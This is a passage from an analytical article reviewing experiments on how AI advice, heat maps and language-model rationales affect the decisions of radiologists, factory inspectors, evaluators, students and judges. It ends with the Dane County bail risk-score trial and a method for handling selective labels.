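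Gaube and colleagues offer better evidence, reporting in their abstract that marked-up advice reduced under-reliance. Since people can only under-rely on advice they receive, this probably means they rejected correct advice less often with the marks than without them. If so, the marks raised accuracy on scans where the advice was correct, because rejecting correct advice on a yes-or-no question means giving the wrong answer. The abstract does not give the size of the improvement or indicate whether the marks also led people to accept more wrong advice.

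### Why rejecting correct advice cost more

The trial's main conclusion is that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This is partly because each reader received correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on ten, and so had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In the notation used earlier, under-reliance lowers accuracy by *a*·(1 − *r*) and over-reliance lowers it by (1 − *a*)·(1 − *s*). With *a* = 0.8, rejecting 15% of the correct advice causes six mistakes, as many as following 60% of the wrong advice.

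Yesil's definition of under-reliance also favours this conclusion, because it covers any final decision that conflicts with accurate advice, including mistakes that readers would have made anyway. A reader who never looked at the advice and judged 80% of scans correctly, whether the advice was right or wrong, would make eight mistakes of under-reliance and two of over-reliance.

The trial allows a fairer count because each reader also judged every scan without advice. Researchers could count the scans that a reader got wrong alone and again with correct advice, which measures the help the reader failed to use. They could then compare that number with the scans the reader got right alone but wrong with bad advice, which measures the harm the model caused.

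There is separate evidence that experts give models too little weight. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists partly underweighted the model's information relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A person and a model looking at the same X-ray may make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

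Underweighting the model's advice would also explain why readers in the head-scan trial under-relied on it more often when they were uncertain. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a bleed, and the model flags scans with a bleed four times as often as scans without one. A flag should move the odds from 3:7 to 12:7, a chance of 63%. A reader who only doubles the odds gets 6:7, or 46%, and wrongly calls the scan clear. The same underweighting would not change the decision of someone who started at 2% or 90%. But people are wrong more often about scans they find hard, with or without advice, so the link with uncertainty does not prove that underweighting caused the under-reliance.

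*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people checking facts online responded too little to a model's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that AI advice raised accuracy by only 2 points on average and that failing to use it was more common and more harmful than misplaced trust. Those professionals gave their own answer first, which may have made them more inclined to stick to it.

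Under-reliance is not the greater danger everywhere. A model that is right only half the time gives experts as many chances to follow wrong advice as to reject right advice. In Jabbour's study, heat maps did not protect hospital doctors from a model that was systematically wrong.

### A reason or a second prediction

Senoner and colleagues write that the heat map adds no information "from an AI perspective", because both groups saw the same score. They argue that it helps experts by letting them compare the model's reasoning with what they know. But a mark on a circuit board also indicates where the defect may be, and a worker could search there without caring why the model gave the board a low score.

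Some of the factory results better fit the idea that heat maps help by showing workers where to look. The model flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, but workers who saw only its score caught an average of 23, so they must have approved an average of at least three defective boards that the model had flagged. They probably saw a low score, looked for a few seconds and found nothing wrong.

The researchers repeated the task with lay people recruited online, expecting them to benefit less because they lacked the knowledge to judge an explanation. Heat maps raised the lay people's balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (interval 2.8 to 9.7) and their share of defects found by 11.3 points, nearly the same as for the factory workers. If the benefit depended on checking the model's reasoning against years of experience, lay people should have gained much less.

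The X-ray results fit less well, because a search tip should have helped radiologists find more lesions but did not. Perhaps a heat map that highlighted nothing suspicious helped them dismiss a shadow they would otherwise have reported.

Marks on a scan can help even when they don't explain a model's answer. Senoner and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), used experts' annotations in place of a real model's explanations. Those annotations could show a doctor where to look, but not how any model reached its answer.

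If a mark is a second prediction, it can also be wrong. The Radiological Society of North America reported on doctors who read X-rays with either "local" explanations, which marked a place on the image, or "global" ones, which did not. Accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones when the AI's advice was right, but 23.6% and 26.1% when it was wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested highlights on an inspection task with a much less reliable model. The highlights helped when the model was right, but they hurt performance or made no difference when it was wrong, which offset the benefit.

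Senoner and colleagues take the factory result as support for policies that promote transparent algorithms. If the gain came from being told where to look, a factory could get the same benefit from a separate program that draws boxes around suspected defects, with no explanation of the first model. The result would then be little evidence about whether it helps to explain a loan decision, which involves no image to search.

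### Measuring what the mark adds

How much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the mark depends on what information they already have. If they have the score and use every pixel perfectly, they gain nothing, by the proof from Guo and colleagues described earlier. But a worker who looks at a board for five seconds takes in much less than the image contains.

Guo and colleagues therefore also define a human-complementary value, which starts from the decisions people make without help. Let H be a person's unaided decision, P the model's score and M the mark, and let R be the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. The most that the mark can add is then

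value of the mark = R(H, P, M) − R(H, P).

To estimate this, researchers collect unaided decisions and group the cases by unaided decision and score. They count the defective cases in each group and choose the more common answer for that group. R(H, P) is the share of cases where these answers are correct. To get R(H, P, M), they divide each group further by what the mark shows and choose again. They should measure both shares on cases that were not used to choose the answers, since small groups will otherwise show patterns that are only chance.

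Suppose a model gives the same doubtful score to 100 boards, 50 of which are defective. In a quick look, an inspector correctly judges 35 of the defective boards and 35 of the good ones. The mark falls on a component for 40 of the defective boards and 10 of the good ones, and on glare or dust for the rest. Assume the inspector's errors are independent of errors in the mark's placement.

| Board | Defective | Good | Best decision |
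|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector suspects a defect, mark on a component | 28 | 3 | Reject |
| Inspector suspects a defect, mark on glare or dust | 7 | 12 | Approve |
| Inspector sees no defect, mark on a component | 12 | 7 | Reject |
| Inspector sees no defect, mark on glare or dust | 3 | 28 | Approve |

The best decisions are right for 28 + 12 + 12 + 28 = 80 boards. Without the mark, the best policy is to trust the inspector, who is right about 70. The mark is therefore worth ten boards, but its value changes with the starting point:

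| What the decision-maker already has | Right without the mark | Right with the mark | Value of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Score and quick look | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Score and a complete examination that finds every defect | 100 | 100 | 0 |

So the mark can add a lot of information for a hurried inspector but none for an ideal inspector who has the whole image, even though the model's score is the same in every row.

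Suppose that real inspectors are right about 70 boards with the score alone and 78 with the mark. Their gain of eight is below the ceiling of ten, so the information in the mark could explain all of it. If they were right about 88, the mark's information could not explain the whole gain of 18, and they must have gone back to the image and seen something they had missed. If the mark always fell in the centre of the board, its value would be zero, and any gain would have to come from something else, such as inspectors looking for longer.

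*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses this kind of ceiling to compare models, and finds that people's decisions improve more when the model has more information that they lack. The ceiling holds however people reason, but only if the researchers have counted all the information people use. In the head-scan trial, that would include the patient information as well as the scan. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges that the method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain, and that real people may gain less.

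That paper also suggests that explanations could be used to draw attention to facts that the model has taken into account and the person has missed. In the factory, a tiny missing component could be such a fact. But explanations don't always supply these facts. In one analysis by Guo and colleagues, the features of the cases contained a lot of useful information missing from people's decisions, while the explanations alone contained little of it.

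This calculation requires unaided decisions, which the head-scan trial collected and Senoner's experiments did not. A new factory experiment could collect them and also test the two interpretations directly. One group would see the score with its heat map. Another would see the score with plain boxes around suspected defects in the same places, presented as a separate detector's output. If both groups did equally well, the gain would come from knowing where to look. If the heat-map group did better, the extra gain would come from knowing that the marked areas were the reason for the score.

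## Written reasons from language models

A heat map shows where a model's score came from, but the expert has to work out what that means. A language model can write out its reasons in prose that anyone can follow, and those reasons usually support the answer it has just given. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such fluent text can lead people to accept wrong outputs.

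The reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Grad-CAM computes its map from the network's internal values, whereas a language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and they can mention a shadow on a scan that played no part in the diagnosis. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V generated the justifications for diagnoses that a different model had made.

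A language model's written reasons could still help experts notice something they had missed. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of experts the same model answers and showing the reasons to only one group.

### Radiologists and three formats of advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came close to that comparison. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The study randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis without explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

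| Format | Radiologists | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups saw different diagnoses for some cases. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, and it got 16 cases right instead of 15. Each case counts for 5 points of accuracy, and radiologists adopted correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so one more correct diagnosis could raise accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The reasoning might then account for only about 3 points, a difference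 that chance could easily produce between groups this small.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. But the regression did not adjust for the difficulty of the cases that GPT-4 got right in each format. The second analysis used only cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time alone, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, which is too few to rule out a useful benefit.

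GPT-4's written reasoning made more difference when the model was right than when it was wrong. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists followed it 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% of the time with the bare diagnosis. When it was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. These results give little support to the paper's explanation for the gain, which is that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups, so the oversight effect was negative in every format.

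The list of five diagnoses mostly adds more predictions. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in three more, so the second entry added information that an ideal reader could have used. The last three entries never contained the correct diagnosis. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it at least 63% of the time, even though the correct diagnosis was second in three of those seven cases. The list also includes justifications, which are explanations, but this experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the additional diagnoses.

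### Screening early-stage innovations

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington report an experiment with the comparison that the radiology study lacked. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to Harvard D3) made 3,002 decisions about 48 real entries to a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

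*The Narrative AI Advantage*, a working paper (Lane 2025), found that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. A rationale from GPT-4 made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria evaluators were 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 when it gave one. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Following the advice more often did not produce better decisions. Lane and colleagues found that both AI groups made better decisions than the unaided group, but that rationales added no further improvement. A 2026 version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations led to better decisions and that rationales substantially increased false negatives, meaning good proposals that evaluators rejected.

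Rationales may have affected which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators working without AI agreed with GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time, though they hadn't seen them. Agreement was about 75% in both groups that used AI, with or without rationales. Evaluators who were given rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject.

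The researchers think that evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. This would matter most for subjective criteria, such as how promising an idea is, because nothing in the proposal could prove the rationale wrong. A case for rejection is also easy to make, because almost any early-stage proposal has a real weakness. An evaluator who finds that weakness may feel that they have verified the recommendation, even though good proposals have weaknesses too. Rejecting also feels safer, since it commits no money and nobody is likely to find out what the idea might have become.

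The study offers some evidence for this account. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's rejections on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the rejections came with a rationale. But evaluators who already doubted a rejection may have looked at it more closely, so closer reading may not have caused the overrides.

A "good" proposal here is one that a panel of four human experts would have advanced. Nobody observed which proposals would have succeeded if funded, and four experts can split evenly on a close case. Suppose the panel misjudges a share *e* of the proposals, and its mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators' own. If evaluators are truly right in a share *A* of cases, their measured accuracy is

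*A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*,

and any true difference between two groups shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With a panel that is wrong about 15% of proposals, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 7. Random mistakes by the panel would therefore tend to hide the harm from rationales, not create it.

A more serious problem is that the panel and the evaluators may share tastes. If both are wary of unconventional ideas, the study will count some bad rejections as correct. The panel may also be unusually generous towards a certain kind of proposal, in which case a sensible rejection will count as a false negative. The study is therefore good evidence that rationales moved evaluators away from the panel's judgments, but weaker evidence that they made evaluators reject ideas that would have worked.

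### Medical students who changed their minds

Diagnoses can be checked against a firmer standard. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 teaching cases each, all with known answers. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive the advice with or without reasons, and as either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities. GPT-4o's advice was correct about 73% of the time with or without reasons, so this experiment avoids the main problem with the radiology study.

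Accuracy here means the probability that a student placed on the correct diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, reasons raised it by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The paper is a draft, and its figures are slightly inconsistent. In its main table, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.7% with correct advice, or 6.3 points, and fell from 14.3% to 9.4% with wrong advice, or 4.9 points. The draft reports an overall benefit of about 3.2 points, which fits the table. The abstract's figures give only 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or 1.9 points.

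Under the break-even calculation used for skin images, reasons would help these students on average if the model were right more than 44% of the time, based on the table's figures, or 52%, based on the abstract's. GPT-4o's accuracy was well above both thresholds.

The effect depended mostly on whether the student and the model disagreed:

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons | Explanation effect |
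|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Written reasons moved students towards the model's answer by about 14 points, whether the student or the model was right. The draft's introduction links the two large effects to students' uncertainty, but its results section links them to whether students' initial answers were right. The difference affects who is at risk, because the harm fell on students who already had the correct answer.

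Khanna and colleagues also estimated how much students trusted the advice. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis probability *p*, and a model with accuracy μ then recommends it. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

*p*μ / [*p*μ + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ)/4].

A student who gives an answer a 30% chance of being right should raise that to about 83% when a model that is right 73.4% of the time recommends it. The researchers ran the formula backwards to find the model accuracy that would justify each student's actual change. When the advice was right, students changed their estimates on average as if the model's accuracy were 83.9% without reasons and 88.2% with them, which would take the 30% student to 90% and 93%. When the advice was wrong, the implied accuracies were 75.8% and 79.2%. Students therefore gave the advice too much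 weight even without reasons, and reasons raised the implied accuracy by another 3 or 4 points whether the advice was right or wrong.

This benchmark applies the same accuracy to every case. Students could reasonably trust a model more on easy cases, so some of the apparent excess trust may be justified. Differences in case difficulty are less likely to explain the increase caused by reasons, because random assignment should have given both groups similar cases.

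Showing probabilities did not protect students from bad reasons. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered their performance by 6.6 points if the advice gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it gave a single diagnosis, although the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that written reasons made people rely more on the model's predictions without making them more accurate than people who saw the predictions alone. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), reasons raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but only the larger gain was statistically significant by itself. The improvement came from accepting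 right advice, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them.

### A claim that its authors softened

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) originally made the stronger claim that written reasons substantially reduce people's ability to recover from a model's errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

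The claim concerned visual puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing a prediction, and finally after seeing either a written rationale or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and was 48.8% with the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 100 students to five conditions, with ten puzzles each. A third study gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. For the second and third studies, the researchers chose questions on which the model was right six times out of ten.

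| Accuracy | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| Prediction only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and model's written reasons | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and experts' written reasons | not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Prediction and model's probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Model alone | 60% | 60% |

On the puzzles that the model got wrong, students found the right answer 16.2% of the time with written reasons and 37.5% with the model's probabilities for each option. Each condition had 20 students with four wrong predictions each, so these rates amount to 13 and 30 right answers out of 80. The original paper called the differences between conditions in recovery from the model's errors highly significant, but it reported the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and two different outcomes would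 almost never produce the same one. The revised version reports p = 0.055 for recovery, describes the differences as not statistically significant, and concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

The revision is sensible, although a p-value of 0.055 does not prove that the displays work equally well. The original claim also relied on the wrong comparison, because accuracy could differ between reasons and probabilities if probabilities help, even if reasons do no harm. Reasons raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with the prediction alone, but this increase was not statistically significant.

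The LSAT result holds in both versions and is the strongest evidence here that written reasons can help. Adding reasons to the model's prediction raised students' accuracy by 24 points. Students with reasons followed right predictions 89.2% of the time instead of 62.5%, and found the right answer after a wrong prediction 47.5% of the time instead of 27.5%. The model was right on six questions in ten, so the first change contributes 16 of the 24 points and the second contributes 8. Students with reasons also beat the model by 12.5 points, a positive oversight effect that would have been smaller with the first change alone.

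Cohen and colleagues suggest that reasons work better when they take the same form as the problem. A student can check a written argument against an LSAT passage line by line, and may spot the flaw in a bad argument for a wrong option. The student must turn a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes before checking it. The two tasks also used different models and explanations, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

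The revised paper still gives identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery on the LSAT, so at least one of them is probably wrong, though a 24-point difference is probably too large for a correction to eliminate. The small number of questions is a more serious weakness. The model's prediction was wrong on only four, so a single rationale that revealed the mistake could have raised recovery by up to 25 points, more than the entire 20-point gain. The participants were science and engineering students whose English the researchers had not formally tested, and a rationale may have helped some of them just by restating a difficult passage.

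### Reasons trained on people's decisions

Developers usually train language models to get answers right or to write text that people like. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to write explanations that lead people to the right decision. People had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The explanations listed hints, such as to look for em dashes, but did not give a verdict.

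The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw posts with ordinary hints from leading language models. They used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how a reader will respond to a given post and set of hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, a language model with public weights, to write hints that would earn a high reward from the simulator. Leaving aside penalties for long or unusual text, the reward was

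reward = log *q*,

where *q* is the simulated chance that a reader decides correctly. Because of the logarithm, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 earns about six times as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so training concentrates on hints that badly mislead people.

In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions in seven conditions. Without hints, they were right 50.2% of the time (interval 47.6% to 52.8%), no better than guessing. With the trained hints, they were right 63.8% of the time (62.2% to 65.3%). With five other sets of hints, accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of these sets came from a model trained on people's preferences. People preferred its hints to ordinary ones in 62% of comparisons, but judged only about 54% of posts correctly when using them. The method that produced the 63.8% result also raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7% when people guessed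 which American party a politician's speech came from.

The controls show that the content of the hints mattered. All six sets came from versions of Qwen 3.6 and used the same format, so extra text on the screen cannot explain why one set did so much better. The comparison has two smaller problems. The conditions were not all available on the website at the same time, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent, and volunteers could stop whenever they liked.

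The controls do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because no group saw the model's verdict without the hints. Hints can reveal a verdict without stating it. Shu and colleagues had another language model judge which way the hints pointed. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained hints pointed to an AI author, compared with less than 40% in each of the other sets of hints. The reward encourages this because it is as high for a hint that gives away the right answer as for one that teaches the reader to recognise AI writing.

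Showing participants only a verdict might have worked better still. A version of Qwen 3.6 trained to classify the posts itself was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for people with the trained hints. Participants who saw only the model's verdict would have beaten 63.8% if they had copied it on more than about two fifths of the posts and guessed on the rest.

The key assumption is that people guess on the rest, and an experiment could test it. One group would see only the verdict implied by the trained hints, and another would see both the verdict and the hints. Both groups would then judge new posts without help. The second group should do better on the new posts if people had learned from the hints what to look for, but both groups should fall back to about 50% if the hints had only revealed the model's answer.

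## Judges with and without a risk score

In the experiments described so far, researchers could check every answer because they knew which patients were ill and which circuit boards were defective. Researchers can't check a judge's decision to jail a defendant before trial in the same way, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure, despite this gap, whether a risk score improves a judge's decisions. The researchers applied it to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the trial as the first in the field to randomise a risk score in real judicial decisions.

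### The Dane County trial

At a defendant's first court appearance, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The choice doesn't completely determine who stays in jail, because some defendants pay their bail and some with a signature bond are held at the request of another authority, such as immigration.

The risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates the defendant's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The PSA is much simpler than the models in earlier sections. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights seem to come from a standard statistical model, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. A fixed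 formula then combines the three ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the PSA, and the same judge decided the other cases without it. The trial had no arm with a separate explanation, so it can measure the effect of the prediction but not the effect of an explanation.

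The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it, so they could compare it with the judge's decision each time.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
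| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% with it, an increase of 5.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.7). Most of the agreement therefore did not result from the PSA's influence. The 70% figure is for cases where the judge did not have the PSA, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it.

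The PSA changed some decisions about who should get cash bail but hardly changed how many people got it. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases both with and without the PSA. When given the PSA, the judge rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of its recommendations for a signature bond.

### Selective labels

A judge can err by releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, or by detaining one who would not have committed one. Court records show only the first kind of mistake because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, a limitation called the selective labels problem.

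This problem arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes people can see. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have rejected, the repayment records showed which of them was right. There were no such records for loans that the officer had rejected and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

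Released defendants may be a poor guide to how detained defendants with similar records would have behaved, because a judge may notice things that the records omit, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. If two defendants have the same record and the judge detains only one of them, that defendant may well have been the riskier one.

### How the unknown number cancels

The solution by Ben-Michael and colleagues doesn't require guessing what any detained defendant would have done. To keep the derivation short, call a signature bond "release" and cash bail "detention". In one arm of the trial, let *G* be the number of defendants who would behave if released, and let *B* be the number whom the judge releases and who do behave. Every defendant counted in *G* is either released, and so counted in *B*, or wrongly detained. Therefore

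wrongful detentions = *G* − *B*.

Researchers can count *B* but not *G*. But because they assigned cases to the arms at random, *G* should be the same in both, apart from chance. Write *B*₁ for the arm with the score and *B*₀ for the arm without it. The change in wrongful detentions is then

(*G* − *B*₁) − (*G* − *B*₀) = *B*₀ − *B*₁.

The unknown *G* has cancelled, leaving two numbers that researchers can count. (The journal article prints one line of this argument with the wrong sign. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), a longer preprint with the same title, has it right.)

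Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each arm. The last two rows try out different values of *G*.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 580 | +20 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Wrongly detained, if 700 would behave | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Wrongly detained, if 800 would behave | 240 | 220 | −20 |

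Wrongful detentions fall by 20 whatever the value of *G*, and the number of released defendants who misbehave stays at 140, so the score prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. We still don't know how accurate the judge is in either arm, because total mistakes could fall from 280 to 260 or from 380 to 360.

The rise in releases alone would not have shown an improvement. If all 20 of the extra released defendants had misbehaved, *B* would have stayed at 560, wrongful detentions would not have changed, and the score would have caused 20 extra mistakes.

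The cancellation is exact only on average, because one arm may by chance get more defendants who would behave if released. With 1,000 cases per arm, the 95% interval around the estimate of 20 fewer detentions would run from about 63 fewer to 23 more. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect an effect that would matter to a court.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ in importance, and they hurt different people. A wrongful detention harms the defendant, while a harmful release harms the victim of the new crime. If a wrongful detention is *ℓ* times as bad as a harmful release, then

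change in total harm = change in harmful releases + *ℓ* × (change in wrongful detentions).

D'Amour points out that calculating this requires only the release rate and the share of all cases that end in a harmful release, which evaluators often track already.

### Assumptions behind the method

Random assignment makes the defendants in the two arms similar, but the cancellation also requires that a released defendant would behave the same way in either arm. The score must therefore affect outcomes only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants they had a high risk score and the warning changed their behaviour.

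*G* could also differ between the arms for a less obvious reason. Judges in Dane County can attach other conditions to release, such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If seeing the PSA led the judge to order more monitoring, and monitoring prevented crimes, more defendants in the arm with the PSA would behave if released, and *G* would no longer cancel.

The method also assumes that the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, since someone arrested several times could otherwise appear in both arms. But a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may still learn how it weights a criminal record and apply the same reasoning to the rest. The arms would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's effect.

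Finally, the method scores a decision only by what the defendant would do if released. It therefore counts cash bail as correct for a defendant who would commit a crime whatever the judge decided, even though bail prevents nothing in that case. The published version of an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), separates these defendants from those whose crimes detention would prevent, but this requires stronger assumptions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that analysis also found no significant effect of the PSA on the quality of decisions.

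### The effect of giving the judge the score

About 25% of the defendants committed a new crime, 18% missed a court date and 5% committed a new violent crime. The journal article focuses on new crimes of any kind. Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the figures behind the article's charts. The table below converts them to mistakes per 100 defendants. A positive number means the option named first makes more mistakes.

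| Comparison | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond followed by a new crime | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the PSA, compared with judge alone | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.7) | +1.8 (−1.8 to 5.4) | +4.2 (−2.8 to 11.2) |
| PSA alone, compared with judge alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| PSA alone, compared with judge with the PSA | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

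The brackets in the first row show 95% confidence intervals. The other two rows give ranges because some outcomes are unknown, and these ranges would be wider if they also allowed for chance.

The PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The best estimate is that it led to 4.2 more mistakes per 100 defendants, but that could be due to chance. Given the interval, an improvement of more than about 3 points is unlikely, but harm of up to 11 points is possible. The article's statement that the rate of mistakes was "unchanged" is therefore too strong. The preprint reports no significant improvement for missed court dates or violent crimes either.

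These results are also interim. The article covers about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and according to Shin's document, the researchers followed those defendants for only half of the planned period. The document includes the data to illustrate the method, "not to draw substantive conclusions". Some defendants recorded as having behaved may have committed a crime later. The full results could therefore differ, although nothing in the interim data suggests that they will show a large benefit.

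The PSA might still help in some cases. Jabbour and colleagues tried withholding predictions from hospital doctors when the predictions were likely to be wrong, and Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a similar rule for when to show the judge the PSA. Among rules that favoured showing it for higher-risk defendants, the best was to show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two ratings were fairly high. They estimated that this rule would prevent about 1 mistake per 100 defendants compared with never showing the PSA, and that the best rule favouring lower-risk defendants would prevent about 0.9. Because these opposite rules did nearly equally well on the same data, both may reflect chance patterns.

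### Replacing the judge

No defendant in the trial had their bail decided by the PSA alone. Researchers know its recommendation in every case, but they don't always know what would have happened if the court had followed it.

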